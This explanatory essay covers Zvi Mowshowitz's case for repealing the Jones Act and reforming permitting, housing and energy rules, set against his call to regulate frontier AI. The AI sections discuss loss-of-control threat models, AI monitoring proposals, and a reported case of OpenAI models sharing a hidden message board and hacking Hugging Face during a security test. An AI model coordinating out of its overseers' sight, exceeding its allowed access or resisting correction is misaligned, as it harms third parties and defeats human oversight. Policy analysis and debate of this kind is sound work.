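# Zvi Mowshowitz's case for deregulating almost everything except frontier AI

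## What Mowshowitz wants deregulated: shipping, permitting, housing and energy

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers artificial intelligence and public policy. He also founded Balsa Research, a small non-profit that commissions academic studies of laws he considers harmful and plans to draft replacements for them. He wants the United States to remove most of its legal restrictions on shipping goods by sea, building infrastructure and housing, and producing energy. He also wants the government to restrict the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

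Mowshowitz's case for deregulation belongs to what its supporters call the abundance agenda, a programme of removing legal and procedural barriers to building things. When Balsa began, he had no plans for it to work on AI. A year later, *Balsa Update and General Thank You* (Mowshowitz, 2023) loosely connected deregulation to AI, arguing that a country that fixes its bad laws will cope better with AI and will know that it can do sensible things. He still preferred that Balsa help existing AI policy groups rather than start another.

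Balsa prepares evidence and model legislation for when politicians want them, rather than lobbying, because it believes a century of direct advocacy on shipping law has achieved little, according to Balsa Research's *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act*. The distinction is not always strict in practice. Balsa Research's *Springtime in DC* (2025) describes how its one full-time employee testified at a federal hearing in March 2025 against a plan to make exporters send 20 percent of their goods on American-built ships. The government dropped most of the plan, and Balsa claimed 1 to 3 percent of the credit.

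### Shipping and the Jones Act

Balsa's main target is the Jones Act, the part of a 1920 shipping law that governs cargo moving between US ports. Ships carrying that cargo must be built in American yards, at least 75 percent American-owned, US-flagged and crewed by Americans. The building requirement costs the most. EconoFact's *The Jones Act and the Cost of Shipping Between U.S. Ports* (2026) cites three container ships being built in Philadelphia for $330 million each, while an Asian yard would charge at most $75 million for a similar ship. At those prices, companies order few ships and keep old ones running, and their customers use trucks, trains and pipelines wherever they can.

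The fleet of large oceangoing ships that meet the Jones Act's conditions shrank from 181 in 2000 to 93 in 2019, and it has stayed near that number. Balsa Research's *Where Jones Act Vessels Go* (2025) traced the last fifteen port calls of every eligible ship and used how deep each hull sat in the water to tell loaded ships from empty ones. It found 31 cargo ships, nearly all serving Hawaii, Alaska, Puerto Rico and Guam, and 54 tankers, mostly on routes where pipelines are missing or full. Another eight ships were more or less idle. Only one dry-cargo ship, which carried rocket parts, ran regularly between mainland ports. The count leaves out river and Great Lakes traffic and seagoing tug-barges. Argus Media, which reports on energy markets, counts more than 150 of these tug-barges.

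In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920*, Mowshowitz argues that the decline shows the law failed at its stated purpose, since its backers promoted it as a way to keep a merchant fleet and shipyards ready for war. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, has argued that American yards have been uncompetitive since the world moved on from wooden ships after the Civil War, long before the Act. Mowshowitz largely accepts this, but replies that a country gains far more from having ships than from building them, and that without the Act Americans would have bought theirs abroad and repaired them at home.

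Mowshowitz wants to repeal the Jones Act and compensate those who benefit from it. The Act survives because a few shipyards, carriers and unions gain a great deal from it while everyone else loses a little. He would offer the fleet's owners one and a half times its value (he cites valuations of $4.6 billion and $30 billion), give the shipyards up to $15 billion a year in Navy contracts or subsidies, and pay $2 million to each union worker who is not offered a better union job.

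Mowshowitz guesses that without the Jones Act, Americans would send five to ten times as much domestic freight by water, and that a permanent 3 percent rise in GDP is not obviously the wrong order of magnitude. He calls this an intuitive calculation, and it is shaky because it scales up a jobs-and-output figure from a pro-Act study that he has already dismissed as absurd. Three percent of GDP is about $700 billion a year. *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets* (Kellogg and Sweeney 2025) collects earlier estimates of the Act's cost to the whole economy, which range from about $0.7 billion to $19 billion a year. Mowshowitz objects that such estimates count the added cost of existing shipping but leave out the trade that the Act prevents. That is true of some of them, but the $19 billion figure already assumes that domestic freight would grow as it got cheaper. Gains of $19 billion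 a year would barely cover his most generous package, and gains of $0.7 billion would justify only a much smaller one.

A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that trucking companies and railways would lose business to ships and that their unions are much bigger than the maritime ones. The objection gets stronger the more coastal shipping is forecast to grow, because much of the freight in a fivefold expansion would have to come from trucks and trains.

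### What the Act costs at the pump

The evidence is stronger for petroleum, because a barrel of diesel is the same product wherever it comes from and good price data exist. In 2018 and 2019, Gulf Coast refiners were exporting fuel as far as Asia while the East Coast imported the same fuels across the Atlantic. To estimate what would have happened if foreign ships had been allowed to carry fuel from the Gulf to the East Coast, Kellogg and Sweeney used freight rates for exports from the Gulf to Canada, Latin America and Rotterdam to model how the cost rises with distance. They estimated that shipping on a foreign tanker would have cost $1.23 a barrel from Houston to Port Canaveral in Florida, and $1.84 to New York. Gasoline sold for $2.19 a barrel more on the East Coast than on the Gulf, so on average the trip would have been profitable.

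Their simulation treats each month and each fuel separately. It sends Gulf exports to the southern part of the East Coast first and then further north, stopping when the exports run out or when freight costs more than the price gap. A local price falls only where Gulf fuel replaces all imports, because any remaining imports would still set the price. The two economists estimate that without the Act, East Coast gasoline, jet fuel and diesel would have been $0.63, $0.80 and $0.82 a barrel cheaper, and Gulf Coast gasoline $0.30 a barrel more expensive. Consumers nationwide would have gained $769 million a year and producers would have lost $367 million, for a net gain of about $400 million. They think these estimates are low, partly because the model holds production and consumption fixed.

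A barrel holds 42 gallons, so $0.63 a barrel is 1.5 cents a gallon. Mowshowitz originally misread the figure as 63 cents off the price of gasoline and wondered in his essay what voters would do if they found out. He removed the passage after readers pointed out the mistake. The correction matters politically because a saving of 1.5 cents a gallon is too small to make people protest.

### The 2026 waiver

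On March 17, 2026, while the war against Iran was choking off oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the Trump administration waived the Jones Act for 60 days for fuels, fertiliser and some other goods. It has since extended the waiver three times, making it the longest in the law's history. In August it replaced the blanket permission with a review of each voyage. The company names its ship, its cargo and a national defence reason, the Maritime Administration checks whether a qualifying American ship is available, and the Department of War decides. Schuler (2026) reports in *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days as U.S. Maritime Groups Sound Alarm* that the latest extension keeps that procedure and runs from November 16, 2026 to February 14, 2027.

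Shipments rose quickly in response. In a US Energy Information Administration analysis, *Waterborne shipments from the U.S. Gulf Coast increased in April and May*, Troderman (2026) found that shipments from the Gulf to the West Coast reached 190,000 barrels a day in April, up from under 30,000 in January and February. Shipments to the East Coast, a much larger trade, rose to 11 percent above their previous record. Puerto Rico began buying American propane in bulk, after having bought it from as far away as Nigeria because no eligible ship could bring it from the mainland.

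Foreign ships had made 338 voyages by mid-November, according to Cato Institute figures reported in *Trump To Extend Shipping Waiver For Oil, Fertilizer For 90 Days* (Dlouhy, 2026). Most of the voyages came early. *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (MarineLink, 2026) reports about 300 waivers under the blanket rules and 48 since August, and *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver* (Murray, 2026) reports a 73 percent drop in voyages.

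The waiver's savings look modest. *The Jones Act Petroleum Waiver* (2026), by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours extending the waiver or repealing the Act, estimates that it would lower shipping costs by $100 million to $110 million from March to November, with minimal effect on gasoline prices. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation dates from early September and assumes that traffic would continue at the pace of the first 160 days, which it did not.

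Supporters of the Act base their best case on these results. The American Maritime Partnership, the industry's main lobby, paid the consultancy Navigistics to examine the first 78 completed voyages. *Report Challenges National Security Case for Extended Jones Act Waiver* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the findings. Navigistics found that none of the voyages carried military fuel, that American ships were available for about 87 percent of them, and that Chinese yards had built 23 percent of the foreign vessels. It found no credible sign of cheaper gasoline. Supporters also argue that shipyards need orders to still exist when a war comes. The Maritime Executive's *Study* reports a PwC estimate, made for another pro-Act group, that a prolonged waiver could in the worst case cost the yards $2.6 billion in lost demand.

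Both sides agree that the Jones Act adds only a cent or two to the price of a gallon of gasoline. This helps the Act less than its defenders suppose, because it is still a cost and most of what Mowshowitz objects to doesn't concern gasoline prices. Whether American ships were available for the voyages made under the waiver is harder to settle. Argus Media, which has no stake in repeal, also judged that most of the early voyages probably had eligible vessels nearby, but those vessels may already have been hired. Cato Institute's *Jones Act Waiver Tracker* (2026) describes the eligible tankers as fully employed, so that foreign ships carried cargo that would otherwise not have moved. Balsa Research found that the waiver had no effect on how the American ships operated. Both organisations want the law changed, so their readings deserve the same caution as the industry's.

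On security, Bazilian, Matisek and colleagues (2026), in *The US paper fleet*, reply that the closure of Hormuz was the sort of emergency the Act was meant for, and that the White House responded by suspending it. Mowshowitz had made a similar argument before the war, noting that the military's own transport fleet consists largely of foreign-built ships and that American yards depend on imported parts. He would keep the American-flag requirement if necessary and pay directly for the capacity the military needs, as it already does with airlines, which commit planes for emergencies in return for peacetime business. That would be cheaper, provided Congress kept paying. A shipyard owner might reasonably prefer the Act, because its cost is hidden in freight bills, while Congress would have to approve a subsidy in every budget.

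The waiver cannot show what repeal would do, because it mostly covers bulk cargoes and 90 days is too short to justify buying a ship or building a terminal. The revival of general coastal trade that Mowshowitz hopes for remains untested.

### Permitting

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Mowshowitz argues that the law has become a contest over paperwork. Developers file documents, opponents sue on the ground that the documents are incomplete, and developers file longer ones next time. He says reviews take years whether or not a project threatens any harm, and that a project with complete papers can go ahead even if it makes no sense.

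Mowshowitz would repeal NEPA and replace it. Where the law now requires a full review, a qualified private firm would do an independent cost-benefit analysis with a fixed deadline and a budget proportional to the project's cost. During the analysis, the developer could change the plans or offer compensation to people the project would hurt, and the firm would account for those changes. The government would then assemble a panel of all the major stakeholders to consider whether the analysis was credible and complete, hear objections, and vote on whether the project should proceed. If the panel approved the project, nobody could sue to stop it, but people who believed it harmed them could still sue for damages.

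That last step changes the most. Opponents today can threaten delay, which may cost a developer more than any damage the project would do. Under this scheme they could threaten only a bill for actual harm. It works less well for harm with no obvious claimant, such as the loss of a species, which would be ignored unless the analysis or the panel accounted for it. The panel could also become the new bottleneck. Mowshowitz accurately calls the proposal a rough start. He does not specify who counts as a major stakeholder or how large a majority a project needs, and a unanimity rule would give every opponent a veto.

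### Housing

Most of the rules that stop Americans from building homes are local, such as zoning codes and permit processes in which neighbours have a say. Mowshowitz accepts the "housing theory of everything", the idea that a shortage of homes causes many other economic and social problems. He thinks reformers have made remarkable progress in cities and states, and he wants Balsa to work at the federal level because few others do.

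Mowshowitz argues that moving housing decisions from town councils to Congress should give the general wish for cheaper homes more weight against local objections. Even homeowners tend to agree that the country needs more housing, but they resist new buildings on their own street, and town councils hear those complaints more than Congress, which answers to the whole country. The federal government, unlike any city, also influences interest rates and home loans, controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (the two companies that back much of the mortgage market), and can set national standards. Mowshowitz believes it could also invoke its constitutional power over interstate commerce, because housing markets cross state lines.

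Mowshowitz does not say how the federal government should use its powers over housing. It could, for instance, attach conditions to mortgage support or overrule local zoning. These laws would differ greatly and face very different opponents. Either would also strengthen the federal government, and he is willing to centralise power to get more building.

### Energy

Mowshowitz argues that rules written for other purposes, or officials acting on their own preferences, stop both green and fossil energy projects from going ahead. In 2025 he criticised the federal government for obstructing solar and wind. His proposed replacement for NEPA would make reviewers weigh a project's benefits equally with its harms, a change he thinks matters most for green energy.

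Mowshowitz's most detailed case is offshore wind, where he again blames the Jones Act. Putting up a turbine at sea takes a special installation ship, and for years no such ship was eligible under the Act. In the workaround he describes, barges carry the parts from an American port to a foreign installation ship that has sailed in from Canada. One project off Virginia took over a year this way, when European crews would have needed a few weeks, and such ships can cost more than $300,000 a day to hire. The Danish company Ørsted planned its Ocean Wind project off New Jersey around the first American-built installation ship. The ship ran late, its projected cost rose from $500 million to $715 million, and in 2023 Ørsted cancelled the project, which would have supplied up to 2,200 megawatts. Mowshowitz grants that other regulations would still hinder offshore wind if the Act were repealed.

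The same law restricts shipments of natural gas. The United States produces more liquefied gas than any other country, but when Mowshowitz wrote his essay, no eligible ship could carry it in bulk from Texas to New England, which imported gas instead. Balsa's survey of the fleet has since found one eligible ship, a French-built carrier from 1994 that entered the trade in 2025 through an exception for older foreign tankers. It serves a single power station in Puerto Rico.

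## What he would regulate in frontier AI, and why

Mowshowitz wants tighter control of frontier AI, with the government able to restrict or halt training as models grow more capable. Under his replacement for NEPA, by contrast, nobody could sue to stop a project once a panel had approved it. He argues that AI systems smarter than people may arrive soon and that nobody yet knows how to keep them under control. He also argues that losing control could kill everyone, and that the companies building these systems would not bear that harm.

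### Superintelligence may come soon

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that, if trends continue, AI systems able to do all remote work, or even to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year, though they might not. He is more confident about what AI will eventually be able to do than about when. In *The Three AI Pills* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that AI is on course to do almost everything better than people within the lifetimes of people alive today, except work that specifically requires a human.

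Many people who expect AI to improve a great deal doubt this. They point out that chips are limited and experiments take time, and they think extra intelligence stops being useful somewhere near the level of a clever human. Mowshowitz calls that last idea "Intelligence Denialism". He replies that a system can be far above humans without being all-powerful. In his view, a system that merely combined every mental skill people already have, and ran faster, more cheaply and in many copies, would beat anyone. He therefore avoids arguing from exotic inventions such as self-replicating nanomachines, which he thinks are rather likely but hard to defend.

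A commenter on the essay put the objection better, suggesting that intelligence may be like roundness. You can always make a ball rounder, but after a while it makes no practical difference. This only partly answers Mowshowitz's argument, because running an AI faster and in more copies helps even if each copy is no cleverer than a person. His argument doesn't establish how fast such a system could change the physical world, and he concedes that some things would still take time. He also notes that agriculture is 10,000 years old, industry 300, computers 80 and language models 8, but a list of milestones drawn up today will nearly always include more from the recent past.

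He considers it wrong but reasonable to think that AI will stop short of superintelligence, and he would take the idea more seriously if progress clearly slowed for a sustained period. Much of his programme does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He argues that even people who expect AI only to keep improving have good reason to support more safety testing, auditing, transparency and liability. The forecast matters most for measures with serious downsides, such as a pause.

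### Nobody knows how to control it

Mowshowitz argued in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that AI companies have no real plan for staying in control of superintelligence. As far as he can tell, the alternatives to letting AI systems take charge are either worse or too unstable to last. The only better course he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. But Barak agrees that the present path leads to losing control, and his plan needs a limit on how fast AI progresses, which he does not know how to set.

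Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this is roughly true of today's systems, where safeguards solve most problems in practice. But he thinks Amodei asserts, more than argues, that it will also be true of future systems.

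In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that only about 20 of more than 1,000 people there were working on how to control AI that improves itself. None of this proves that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and a better-run company might have noticed the message board, but Amodei's answer relies on companies being well run.

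### A mistake that nobody could correct

If Congress repealed the Jones Act and regretted it, it could pass the law again. Some shipyards would close in the meantime, the Navy might be short of tankers in a war, and reopening the yards would take years and billions of dollars. But if people lost control of superintelligence and died, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Any survivors might also be unable to correct it if AI systems had enough power to stop them.

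This difference alone cannot justify the exception, because one can imagine a path from almost any technology to extinction. The danger also has to be reasonably likely. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is "probably toast" if AI progress accelerates the way the policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects. Hammond predicts that once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, they will make at least as much progress every day as OpenAI made in the months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, though no experiment can check this in advance.

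Delaying frontier AI also leads to deaths, because it delays cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down. Mowshowitz accepts that stopping and continuing may both do unacceptable harm, but argues that at some level of danger continuing becomes worse. A cure that arrives two years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, so a short delay is much easier to defend than an indefinite ban.

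### Developers do not bear the cost

Companies can already be sued for the damage they cause. Mowshowitz calls this liability vital but, unlike some people, says it is not enough on its own to make them careful, because their incentives would still differ from the public's. A company can lose no more than it owns, which is worth far less than the lives of everyone on Earth, and if humanity went extinct, no court would be left to hold the company liable.

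The people who run these companies have a reason to hold back, since they would die as well, but each may believe that rivals will build the system anyway. Amodei's remedy is a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes works, but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so pushes its competitors to go faster. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is now so great that it makes sense for a company to stop even if nobody else does. In August, Mowshowitz did not yet agree, though he was much less confident than two weeks earlier.

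### Why the rules should come first

Peter Goettler, head of the Cato Institute, objects that the future of AI is too uncertain for comprehensive regulation. In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), Mowshowitz replied that this would be a good objection to rules on particular uses of AI, which people worried about extinction also want to avoid. He said they want rules on the most powerful models because nobody can predict what those models will do. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, some possibly terrifying. Uncertainty still makes rules for these models hard to write, since someone has to decide which models count as dangerous before anyone knows what they can do.

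In his December 2023 Balsa update, Mowshowitz wrote that he wanted the government to know who was training frontier models, and to have the power to restrict training once a model's expected abilities threatened human survival. Owners of large data centres would register them. Developers would register every training run above a certain size, such as the 10^26 arithmetic operations in President Biden's executive order, since repealed. As models grew more capable, developers would have to do more to secure their computers, prevent misuse and guard against extinction. If they did not know how to proceed safely, they would have to stop until they did.

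He expected these rules to amount to a ban on sufficiently capable open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. He also wanted an international effort to extend the rules everywhere. He replied to those who called this impossible that the alternative was unthinkable. That is a reason to try, but it does not explain how to persuade China to adopt the rules or check its compliance.

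Mowshowitz also argued that leaving models alone would eventually lead to more regulation, while strict rules for a few developers would spare everyone else. If anyone could run a model at home that can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, supervising a few companies would no longer be enough. The government would have to police the applications people built with the model, and eventually their computers, because a competent user who has the model more or less has the application.

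The argument is sound where nothing besides controlling the model could prevent the harm. But an amateur who wanted to make a virus would probably need to order DNA, and the companies that sell it can screen their customers. There are fewer such ways to stop a cyberattack, so the case for controlling the model is stronger there.

### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Its advantage is that a developer can work out this total before training starts, when there is no model to test. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

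A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would pass 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A start-up with 1,000 of the same chips would need almost eight years.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, used the same number. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

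A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford large training runs, and the rule starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds a year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 10^26 in 2027 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028, a third of a 10^26 threshold. To keep covering that ability, regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring in smaller developers.

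Mowshowitz expects the price of running AI at a given level of intelligence to fall by orders of magnitude before long, though that price can fall faster or slower than the cost of training. Still, anyone who expects such gains should not expect a number chosen in 2023 to last. His proposal did leave room for change, since it named 10^26 only as an example and tied the stricter safeguards to what models could do.

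### State laws, pacing and Congress

In 2026 the White House published a four-page outline for federal AI law that would have stopped states from regulating AI development. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed parts of it, especially its free speech protections, but could not support it. The outline would have overridden California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both deal with frontier AI, and put essentially nothing in their place. He said he might accept a well-written version that left state laws on frontier risks alone. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law too, and the three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

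By December Mowshowitz had sharpened the distinction. He argued that Congress should override state law on frontier AI only on the specific points that a federal law already covers, though he saw room for Congress to go further on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, made a similar objection to another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, judging it the best framework so far but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

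The FRONTIER Act of July was narrower. It would have blocked new state laws on frontier transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which it covered itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the act would also have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company that developed it. The block on state laws might just pass Mowshowitz's test, and the emergency orders resemble the power to halt that he proposed in 2023. He also supports three bills on chip controls, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, though he says he has not read them in full.

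Much of the 2026 debate has been about "pacing", or controlling how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it. In his second essay on the subject, Amodei asks for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further and that the law should not weaken liability, but he still considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

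Lifland (2026) argues for much more in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible. In August Mowshowitz's position was between the two. He did not think a full pause was warranted yet, but he said this could change quickly and wanted the government to prepare. Otherwise, he warned, it would either act too late or use whatever tools were available.

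Of the proposed methods, he was most interested in requiring developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. He also liked reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and Mowshowitz's preferences only partly address that complaint. Mowshowitz admits that safety cases would be harder to implement than some alternatives and that safety work is hard to define.

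As in 2023, he wants the government to have the ability to slow or halt training before it needs to use it. He now focuses less on registering large training runs and more on examining the evidence that a system is safe. He also defends state laws, which his 2023 plan did not mention, because the federal government has so far offered too little in exchange for overriding them. He treats a pause as something he might support soon.

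### Three cases on the boundary

The line between frontier AI and everything else is hardest to draw for power plants and data centres, because the same electricity and chips can run a customer-service chatbot or train a frontier model. Mowshowitz wants more of both. He welcomed the White House's plan to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, and in 2025 he criticised federal policy on solar and wind partly because China was pulling ahead in energy. In the same passage he complained that everyone was racing for computing power, which then turned into attempts to build human-level AI.

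His 2023 proposals would reconcile these views if they were enacted. The owner could build the data centre freely but would have to register it, and the government could restrict what developers trained there. Until those rules exist, faster permits help frontier developers as much as anyone else. And once a company has spent billions of dollars on a data centre, the government will find it harder to order the company to stop training there. Someone with Mowshowitz's fears might reasonably want the controls in place before permits get faster.

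Among everyday uses, Mowshowitz worries that states will stop AI from giving medical advice by reserving the practice of medicine for licensed humans, a kind of licensing he calls "essentially the worst policy". He would apply any licence requirement to the human and never let it block use of the AI. He also seems likely to oppose legal barriers to self-driving cars, since he lists them among the things that advancing AI will inevitably bring and wants to remove legal bottlenecks to useful AI. He rejected a suggestion that the law should require a robot's controlling model to run on the robot itself, preferring a fail-safe that lets the robot act cautiously if it loses its connection.

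He still wants some rules for everyday AI. Some activities are harmless when they take effort but harmful when AI makes them almost effortless. For example, a website that can afford to serve human visitors may not be able to afford unlimited automated ones, and he defends its right to charge for automated visits. He also accepts age checks on AI services that children are likely to use. These rules involve ordinary regulatory trade-offs, and he does not justify them by the danger of extinction.

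Mowshowitz would restrict open-weight models once they are capable enough. He argued in 2023 that users can easily undo such a model's safety training, and that nobody can secure parameters that are already public. A model that seems harmless on release may also become dangerous later, when someone finds a better way to build on it, and the developer cannot take it back. In December 2026 he wrote that some new AI abilities would be especially frightening if closed American models did not have a large lead, which suggests that he still worries about open-weight models.

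He objects only to publishing models above some level of danger, so developers could keep publishing weaker ones. But nobody has settled where that level is, and regulators have a reason to set it low because published models might be improved later. An American ban also wouldn't stop foreign companies from publishing models, so this part of his plan depends more than any other on international agreement.

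### Why prosperity might make caution easier

Mowshowitz sees deregulation and AI safety as connected causes. In 2023 he argued that champions of technological and economic progress were losing most of their battles, and so had come to treat AI as their last hope, whatever the risks. If housing, energy and science were improving quickly, there would be less pressure to push AI as fast as possible, and people would have more time to think and more to lose.

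It is plausible that richer or faster-growing societies take more care with dangerous technology, but Mowshowitz offers no evidence for it. Growth also supplies the electricity and capital for larger training runs. A successful energy reform could speed up frontier training within a few years, while the public mood might take much longer to change.

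## Does the exception contradict free-market principles?

Mowshowitz distrusts officials who decide whether a wind farm may go ahead, yet he would give officials power over AI training. Critics argue that regulators know less about a business than the people who run it, that organised interests sway them, and that nobody blames them for the homes and power plants that never got built. In their view, AI regulators would have the same weaknesses, so someone who rejects regulators' judgement on housing and energy has no principled reason to accept it on AI.

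Some critics call the exception special pleading. Others attribute it to a general fear of change, and a few would rather risk extinction than live under the controls. Most criticize the position without naming Mowshowitz. Their objection concerns his principles, so it would still apply even if the rules worked as he intends.

### Special pleading

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration on AI, came closest to accusing Mowshowitz himself of the contradiction. In early 2024 they argued about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models but was later vetoed. Mowshowitz had defended the bill partly by saying that nobody enforces American laws to the letter and that other industries innovate under far stricter rules.

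Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that officials enforce many laws as written, such as those governing the construction of nuclear plants. Where they don't, he wrote, the outcome depends on whose discretion counts. He also blamed regulation for holding back innovation outside software, and noted the irony that Mowshowitz largely agrees with him about housing and nuclear power.

Ball was right about that defence of the bill, because someone who objects to the burdens on builders can hardly use them as a benchmark for AI. But Mowshowitz could drop the argument and keep his position if he has another reason for treating AI differently. Ball traced the quarrel to a deeper disagreement about whether AI threatens human existence, and even then he favoured reporting requirements for frontier models.

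The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the general argument more harshly in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*. He also put "existential risk" on a list of ideas hostile to progress, alongside sustainability and the precautionary principle. The point about preventable deaths is serious. Mowshowitz insists on counting the trade that the Jones Act prevents, so he must also count the cures that a slower AI industry would not find in time.

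Mowshowitz does count the deaths that delaying AI would cause, but he also counts the deaths that AI might cause. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Suppose, to be generous to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A one-year delay would then result in the deaths of about 0.7 percent of the people now alive, and it would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Andreessen could answer that a year's delay wouldn't reduce the risk by that much, but that would be an argument about AI, not about whether Mowshowitz is consistent.

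Mowshowitz concedes that the Cato Institute's standard arguments against regulation are mostly correct in most contexts. He objects that Peter Goettler, in applying them to AI, never named a rule to avoid or explained how it would do harm. With the Jones Act, by contrast, Mowshowitz can point to the building requirement and the price of a ship.

### Paying for the risk

Free-market thinkers have generally accepted a limit on what people may do to others, often called the harm principle. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, starts from this principle. If a factory's lead dust threatens the child next door, a libertarian can demand that the owner pay for the damage, which also gives the owner a reason to switch to another metal.

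Insurance is the usual remedy when someone could cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a hundred people each run a 1 percent risk of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average one of them will cause it, so each has to put about a tenth of their wealth into a common fund. Soares regards taking such risks without the money or insurance to cover them as a form of theft, because the risk-taker keeps the gains and leaves the losses to everyone else.

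Ordinary insurance cannot cover extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer would sell the policy for very little. Soares therefore wants developers to pay in advance, directly to every person whose life they endanger. He calls this "apocalypse insurance", though it works more like a fee for permission, and a developer that could not afford the fee would have to stop.

The fee grows quickly with the risk. Suppose people would accept a small chance of death in return for payment at a rate of $1 million per life, well below the figure American agencies use. Compensating 8 billion people would cost $8 billion for a one-in-a-million risk and $80 trillion for a 1 percent risk. A company worth $800 billion would have to give up its entire value to cover a risk of one in ten thousand.

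Someone would have to estimate the risk. Soares suggests large prediction markets, in which traders bet real money on events. But a trader who bet on extinction could never collect, so market prices would tend to understate the danger. An official who set the estimate instead would have much the same power as a regulator.

It is also unclear where the money would come from. Developers might borrow against the wealth their AI would create, but Soares doubts that they have the right to pledge it. If a safer company would have built the same thing a little later, perhaps they should borrow only against the value they add by building it first. He leaves open how to compensate future people, who would never exist if humanity died out.

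The scheme also has a problem with consent. Among 8 billion people, some would refuse at any price, while some who are dying might pay developers to hurry. If one refusal were enough to stop a training run, the same rule would let one person stop planes from flying over their house. Overriding refusals would mean imposing a price on people who had rejected it, which is closer to compulsory purchase than to trade.

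Soares admits that the world lacks the means to carry out his scheme. He instead asks states to enforce a global shutdown, as a last resort that he doesn't expect to succeed. His argument still shows how a believer in markets can have a principled reason to restrict AI.

It also suggests how Mowshowitz's case for deregulation fits with his exception for frontier AI. A wind farm's developers can pay for harm after it happens, as his replacement for NEPA would have them do, but nobody could compensate for extinction, so the same principle could support stopping a training run beforehand. But neighbours who oppose an apartment block also say that it will harm them. To allow the apartment block and stop the training run, Mowshowitz has to judge how large and how likely each harm is.

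### Exceptions that other people make

Mowshowitz remarked in 2025 that many opponents of regulation have their own exception. One of his examples was Matt Parlmer, who is usually wary of new safety rules but wanted it to be illegal for AI models to control robots over an unreliable network. Parlmer feared that a humanoid robot would crush a toddler because a distant server took 20 seconds to respond, and that the crackdown afterwards would be much worse than a rule made now. Mowshowitz makes much the same argument for acting early on frontier AI.

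His other example was Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The internet company Cloudflare and the start-up Browserbase had backed a standard that lets AI agents identify themselves to websites. Tan called the two companies an "axis of evil" and demanded that someone "legalize AI agents". Mowshowitz took this to mean that website owners should lose the right to turn agents away or charge them, and that Tan was implicitly calling for government to step in. Tan did not propose a specific law, so this is partly Mowshowitz's inference.

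Other people's inconsistency would not excuse any inconsistency in Mowshowitz's position. But Parlmer's case shows that someone can dislike regulation in general and still want a rule when bystanders could die.

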